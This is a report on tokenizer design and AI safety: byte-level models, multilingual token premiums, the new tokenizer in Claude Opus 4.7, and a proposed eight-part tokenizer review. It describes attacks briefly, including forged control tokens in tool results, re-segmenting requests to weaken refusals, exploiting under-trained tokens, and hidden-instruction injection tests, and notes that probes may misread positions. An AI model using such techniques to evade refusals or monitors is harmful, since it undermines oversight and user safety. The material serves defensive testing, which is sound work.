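The best evidence that learned boundaries can help comes from Chinese, which has no spaces between words and takes three bytes per character. When Hwang and colleagues trained models on Chinese text, H-Net's chunks averaged 5.81 bytes, compared with 3.62 for Llama 3's tokens, so H-Net's main network ran 38 percent fewer times. On a test of working out what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3 percent, the variant that cut at spaces scored 62.9 percent, and the token model scored 59.9 percent. Learning the boundaries therefore mattered more than it did in English. In a model for many languages, however, the penalty applies to average chunk length, so a developer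 would have to check that small languages don't end up with the shortest chunks.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared translation quality in 27 languages. The table shows five of them. Each score measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Into English, tokens | Into English, bytes | From English, tokens | From English, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
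| German | 41.3 | 42.0 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both models trained on the same data, so the large relative gains for Bengali and Georgian suggest that the tokenizer had been limiting the model's performance. But the translations are still very poor, because reading bytes doesn't make up for a lack of training text. In Vietnamese, the byte model was clearly worse at writing.

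### Auditing a model without a vocabulary

Byte models appear to form something like words by themselves. Wang and colleagues had their plain byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions, mostly near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position repeatedly while it wrote several bytes. This resembles detokenization in token models.

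To test whether these positions hold enough information for the rest of the computation, which attention patterns alone don't show, the researchers averaged the vectors within spans of about four bytes. They then ran part of the network on only the averages, without retraining the model. Seven of its 28 layers, late in the network, could run this way with little loss. The same treatment badly damaged the subword model at nearly every depth. Some of that contrast is expected, because averaging four tokens mixes several words, while four bytes are often parts of the same word.

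The vector near the end of a word is a natural place for interpretability researchers to look for the word's meaning, and it exists for rare names as well as common words. But they have to find the right position for each model, and a five-letter word has five candidate positions at every layer.

Learned boundaries are harder to audit than a published vocabulary. Anyone can read a vocabulary without running the model, and people have found gambling phrases, usernames and leftover fragments by doing so. They can also use it to work out what a text will cost. H-Net has no such list. Its boundaries depend on the weights and the surrounding text, and another training run may place them elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues show a few English passages in which the boundaries often match words and phrases, but these examples are little evidence about other languages.

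The Byte Latent Transformer is easier to check because its patcher is a separate, small model. A developer could publish the patcher, and outsiders could run it on the same document in many languages and count the patches. They would also need to test long documents. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in repetitive material, such as multiple-choice questions, because similar text had appeared earlier. In their largest model, they reset the patcher at every new line, which reduces this drift. Without the reset, a customer charged by the patch would pay different amounts for the same question depending on what came before it.

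## Whether safety teams should take part in choosing the tokenizer

Widely used chat models still read tokens, so every developer has to build a vocabulary or keep an old one. Developers make this choice before they have a model whose behaviour they can test. Alqahtani and colleagues write that developers judge a tokenizer mainly by how well it compresses text, and document little of the process.

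Even large laboratories often reuse an old vocabulary in new models. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.0*, the documentation of a third-party tokenizer library, lists one vocabulary for Meta's models from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and another for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have the same ordinary entries as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, respectively, but different control tokens.

Reusing an existing tokenizer saves engineering work, keeps new models compatible with old software, and makes it easier to train one model to imitate another. Alqahtani and colleagues therefore accept reuse as a default but want developers to test whether the old vocabulary suits the new model. Building a new vocabulary is a one-time expense, while a poor one makes every query longer for as long as people use the model.

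OpenAI seems to have kept its vocabulary for more than two years. According to a reply in *Tokenizer*, a thread ollie266 opened on OpenAI's forum, the company's chat models have used the same one since GPT-4o in May 2024. Willison's *15 posts tagged “tokenization”* describes a later experiment in which William Liu sent 31 texts to seven models from the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families. The token counts matched on every text, for a total of 44,794 per model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the tokenizers are the same, and the test could have missed a few changed entries. If they are the same, GPT-6 also has entries for the Chinese gambling phrases that Finke found in GPT-5's vocabulary.

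### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text" but didn't explain what had improved. It also wrote that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The price per token stayed the same, so a text that takes 1.35 times as many tokens costs 35 percent more to send.

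Others soon measured the increase. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the tokens in two texts with the old and new tokenizers. AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, gives figures by type of content. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* uses traffic from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models.

| Source | Text | Tokens compared with before |
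|---|---|---|
| Willison | Opus 4.7's system prompt | 1.46 times (7,335 against 5,039) |
| Willison | A 30-page PDF | 1.08 times (60,934 against 56,482) |
| AI Beat | English prose | About 1.20 times |
| AI Beat | Computer code | 1.29 to 1.45 times |
| AI Beat | Chinese, Japanese and Korean | Almost unchanged |
| OpenRouter | Customers' requests | 1.32 to 1.45 times |

OpenRouter measured the increase indirectly, by comparing Anthropic's token counts with its own before and after the change, and the texts in the two periods were not identical. Still, several measurements exceed Anthropic's upper figure. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Token counting* now gives a typical increase of about 30 percent.

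The cost of a whole task may rise less than the token count. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 made better use of its tokens on an internal coding test, and OpenRouter found that prompt caching offset most of the increase. But a customer who sends a new document once, without caching, pays for all the extra tokens.

If a change of tokenizer makes English prose take 1.20 times as many tokens and leaves the count for Chinese unchanged, the token premium for Chinese relative to English falls by about a sixth, but Chinese users pay no less than before.

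Anthropic mentions the tokenizer only in the announcement's advice to customers moving from Opus 4.6, not in the section on safety and alignment. In that section, Anthropic reports a similar safety profile overall, with better resistance to prompt injection and slightly weaker results in areas such as overly detailed advice about controlled substances. The company may well have reviewed the tokenizer internally or discussed it elsewhere. But it changed the tokenizer and the model's weights together, so customers can't tell whether the tokenizer contributed to the improvement or the decline.

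Anthropic also publishes system cards, which report on the testing of its models. The table of contents of one card lists prompt injection against coding, browser and computer-use agents, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Such tests could detect harm from a tokenizer without showing that the tokenizer caused it.

The decision to adopt the new tokenizer has affected at least eight models. Besides the model that introduced it, Claude Mythos Preview uses it, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and the token-counting page lists six later models that share it, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

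### What outsiders can inspect

OpenAI publishes its vocabularies in *tiktoken*, an open-source library that anyone can use to see how a sentence splits into tokens or to search the entries for strange strings. The library also includes the tokenizer of the open-weight gpt-oss models, which has 201,088 entries according to *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum.

Anthropic's counting service returns only the number of tokens, which is enough to measure premiums. The lowest usage tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, so a customer could count the tokens in Serval's 1,997 English sentences and their translations into one language in less than a minute. But a count doesn't show where the tokenizer splits a word or which vocabulary entries the model barely learned.

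A company could have good reasons for not publishing a vocabulary. The entries partly reveal what text the tokenizer was trained on, and an attacker could search them for under-trained tokens. Giving the vocabulary to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement would avoid most of this risk and still allow an independent check.

### The case for involving them

In their January 2026 position paper, *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani and colleagues call tokenizer design "a governance decision, not incidental plumbing" and propose an eight-stage process. One of their examples is a model for English and Spanish medical notes that must run quickly on a device in a clinic.

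1. The developer writes down the model's purpose, its languages and its limits on memory and speed.
2. The developer compares existing tokenizers, such as GPT-2's and Llama's, on medical abstracts and decides whether to reuse one, adapt one or build a new one.
3. For a new one, the developer collects suitable text, such as trial reports and radiology notes.
4. The developer sets the rules for cleaning and cutting the text, including awkward strings like "HER-2/neu".
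5. The developer trains the tokenizer, here with 60,000 entries on 25 gigabytes of text.
6. The developer tests it, for example by comparing token counts in English and Spanish.
7. If abbreviations such as "MRI" split badly, the developer changes the tokenizer and tests it again.
8. The developer publishes the tokenizer with its known limitations and the reasons for the design.

They want developers to report the number of tokens per 1,000 characters in each language, the ratios between languages, and the estimated computation needed to train on a fixed amount of data. They also want routine checks for under-trained entries and security tests that cover the tokenizer. They don't assign any of this work to a safety team.

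The paper reports no new experiments and presents its claims as hypotheses. It recommends comparing tokens per character across languages as an easy test that correlates with multilingual performance, but Lopardo and colleagues found no tokenizer measure that reliably predicted scores. The figures it proposes publishing would be a more dependable guide to what a text costs in each language than to how well the model answers.

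Their stronger argument is that checking a tokenizer takes few resources. Many checks need only the tokenizer and some text, and others use an existing model, so a developer can run them without training anything. Finding problems before training also matters more for a tokenizer than for most parts of a model, because the vocabulary is hard to replace later.

Teams that build on someone else's model have even less control. Câmara points out that many "national" language models are foreign models with some extra training on local text. That training can change a model's style, but it normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. The choice of base model can therefore fix a language's token premium for years. In Câmara's measurements, Hindi has a lower premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer (1.53) than on Qwen 2.5's (5.15), while Amharic has a higher one (6.76 compared with 3.83).

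Engineers who compare tokenizers by compression and speed won't discover that someone can forge a tool result in a web page, or that a model stops refusing a request when someone splits it into different tokens, because neither problem affects those measures. Safety staff are more likely to look for such failures. This argument bears most directly on safety teams, though neither Câmara nor Alqahtani and colleagues make it. The choice of tokenizer also affects their tools, because probes and sparse autoencoders use activity recorded at each token. After a change of tokenizer, a monitor that reads the last token of a word may be reading a different piece of the word, so the safety team needs time to refit and retest its tools.

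### The case against

None of the works discussed here argues that safety teams should stay out of choosing the tokenizer. The closest view is that the choice makes little difference, for which Alqahtani and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues (2024) and Jimenez Gutierrez and colleagues (2023). Both cited papers studied performance, not safety.

Alqahtani and colleagues reply with a later finding by Schmidt and colleagues (2025) that different tokenizers keep more than 90 percent of common words as single tokens. Tokenizers therefore differ only on a small part of ordinary text, which explains why average scores barely move. The differences still matter for safety, because an attacker can choose rare strings and forged markers, where tokenizers differ most.

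Research supports the other objections to varying degrees, though none of them comes from an opponent of safety reviews. One is that developers can repair much of the damage later, with methods such as GlitchPatch and consistency training. Câmara cites Churchill and Skiena (2026), who propose adding entries to finished vocabularies and report lower tokenization premiums for 12 languages with little text.

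However, these repairs have drawbacks. Consistency training made small models less accurate. Developers of open-weight models also can't make the people who download a model install a repair that is separate from its weights.

A second objection is that other causes matter more than the tokenizer. A shortage of training text probably explains more of the quality gap for African languages, and forged turns can succeed without control tokens. A safety team with a few weeks might do more good by testing prompt injection on the finished model. This is a strong argument against a long investigation of the vocabulary, but a weaker one against a check that takes an afternoon.

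The third problem is time, because training can't start until the vocabulary is fixed, and a slow review could leave expensive hardware idle. The most informative comparison would also be very expensive. To learn whether one of two tokenizers makes refusals more fragile, a developer would have to train several models with each, to separate the effect from chance, and put them all through the same safety training. Three runs per tokenizer would mean training six models. A laboratory can do this with small models, but nobody has shown that the results would hold for large ones.

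These objections weaken the case for giving safety teams a say over the exact vocabulary size or the choice between BPE and Unigram, since there is little evidence that either affects safety much. The objections don't apply to control tokens, because it is clear how a mistake in handling them affects attacks, the measured effect is large, and testing for such a mistake takes minutes.

### Where the aims conflict

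Reviewers can't simply pick the safest tokenizer, because a choice that helps with one problem often makes another worse. In the table, "inferred" marks effects that follow from how tokenizers work but that the studies discussed here didn't test directly.

| Choice | Cost | Language parity | Arithmetic | Robustness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger vocabulary | Shorter sequences, larger tables | Gaps stay about the same | Worse if it adds long numbers | More rare entries to check (inferred) | More words have a single vector |
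| More entries for neglected languages | English takes slightly more tokens | Better | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | More of their words have a single vector (inferred) |
| One token per digit | Longer sequences for numbers | No clear evidence | Easier to learn | Numbers always split the same way | A number is spread over several vectors |
| Merges across spaces | Shorter sequences | Better in single-language tests | No clear evidence | More rare entries to check | Several words can share a vector (inferred) |
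| Random cuts during training | Worse prediction if the answers vary too | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Better on unusual segmentations | Different cuts of a word get similar vectors |
| Raw bytes | About four times as many steps, unless grouped | Depends on the byte premium | Each digit stays separate | No alternative segmentations | No fixed position for a word |

Normalisation is another example. The standard Unicode rule that turns circled letters into plain ones makes styled text easier to read, but it also turns 10² into 102. A developer who wants to convert styled letters and keep exponents intact would have to write exceptions for mathematical symbols.

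When compression conflicts with other goals, developers often favor compression because it is easy to measure and affects every customer's bill. With Opus 4.7, however, Anthropic accepted longer sequences in return for better processing of text. If the company published what had improved, other developers could judge whether to make the same trade.

The right balance also depends on the product. A company that sells a tool for accountants has good reason to give each digit its own token, even though numbers then take up more tokens. For a public service in Ethiopia, the extra tokens that Amharic text needs matter far more. Safety staff can say which failures would be dangerous in a given use, but they have no special authority to decide how much more English speakers should pay so that Amharic speakers pay less. Whoever is responsible for the product should make that decision, using the figures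 for both languages.

### What a review could consist of

The published tests suggest a review of eight parts. Four of them can take place before the model exists.

1. *Rare entries.* After the last round of filtering, the developer runs the tokenizer over the training text and lists every entry that hardly ever occurs. This adds little work, because the developer has to tokenize the text for training anyway. Engineers can then remove usernames and spam and rebuild the vocabulary. They may have to keep some word fragments, but they can record them for a later repair. Only someone with the training text can run this test.

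2. *Forged control tokens.* A tester types every control marker into a user's message and into a simulated tool result, loads the tokenizer with the software that customers will use, and checks that no reserved number appears. The list has to include the markers for tool calls and reasoning, which developers often forget to protect. Anyone with the tokenizer file and chat template can do this. The developer should repeat it at every release, since DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 show that control tokens can change while the rest of the vocabulary stays the same.

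3. *Languages.* The tester counts tokens in a text with good translations, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compares each language both with English and with its own count on the previous tokenizer. The second comparison would have revealed that Opus 4.7's change did little for Chinese. Customers can run this test on a closed model if the provider has a counting service.

4. *Numbers and names.* The tester checks how the tokenizer cuts numbers of one to ten digits, dates, account numbers and drug names. Groups of three digits from the left are a warning sign for arithmetic. Once there is a model, the tester can ask it to do the same sums with and without commas. The first part needs only the tokenizer.

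5. *Under-trained entries.* After pretraining, the developer runs Land and Bartolo's search on the model, which can find entries that the count missed. With an open-weight model, outsiders can do it too.

6. *Refusals.* After safety training, the safety team sends harmful requests in canonical form, in random segmentations and with misspellings, together with ordinary requests to see whether the model refuses too much. The test has to include requests that the model normally refuses firmly, since those refusals can break too. For a service that accepts only text, the misspellings matter most. For an open-weight model, the team also needs segmentations that someone has chosen to weaken refusal.

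7. *Monitors.* Before release, the team that builds the monitors tests them on translations and on other scripts of the same language. If the tokenizer has changed, it also checks that each probe still reads the intended position.

8. *The file in use.* The company that runs the model checks the tokenizer file whenever the application loads it, and logs token numbers as well as text. This is ordinary security work and doesn't need a safety researcher.

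The tokenizer's engineers could run the first four tests, and safety staff could set the pass marks in advance. If users can forge a control token, the release should wait until it is fixed. A high premium or an awkward way of splitting numbers is a reason to compare alternatives, since fixing either may make something else worse. The later tests usually come too late to change the vocabulary, but they show which repairs the model needs and what to change in the next tokenizer.

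Customers who receive neither the weights nor the tokenizer have fewer options. Two of the eight tests Câmara proposes for buyers are relevant here. In one, the buyer measures the token premium for its own language. In the other, an injection test, the buyer hides an instruction in a document to see whether the system follows it. Câmara notes that much of the protection in large assistants comes from filters outside the model. A buyer who later uses the same model through another provider should therefore repeat the injection test.
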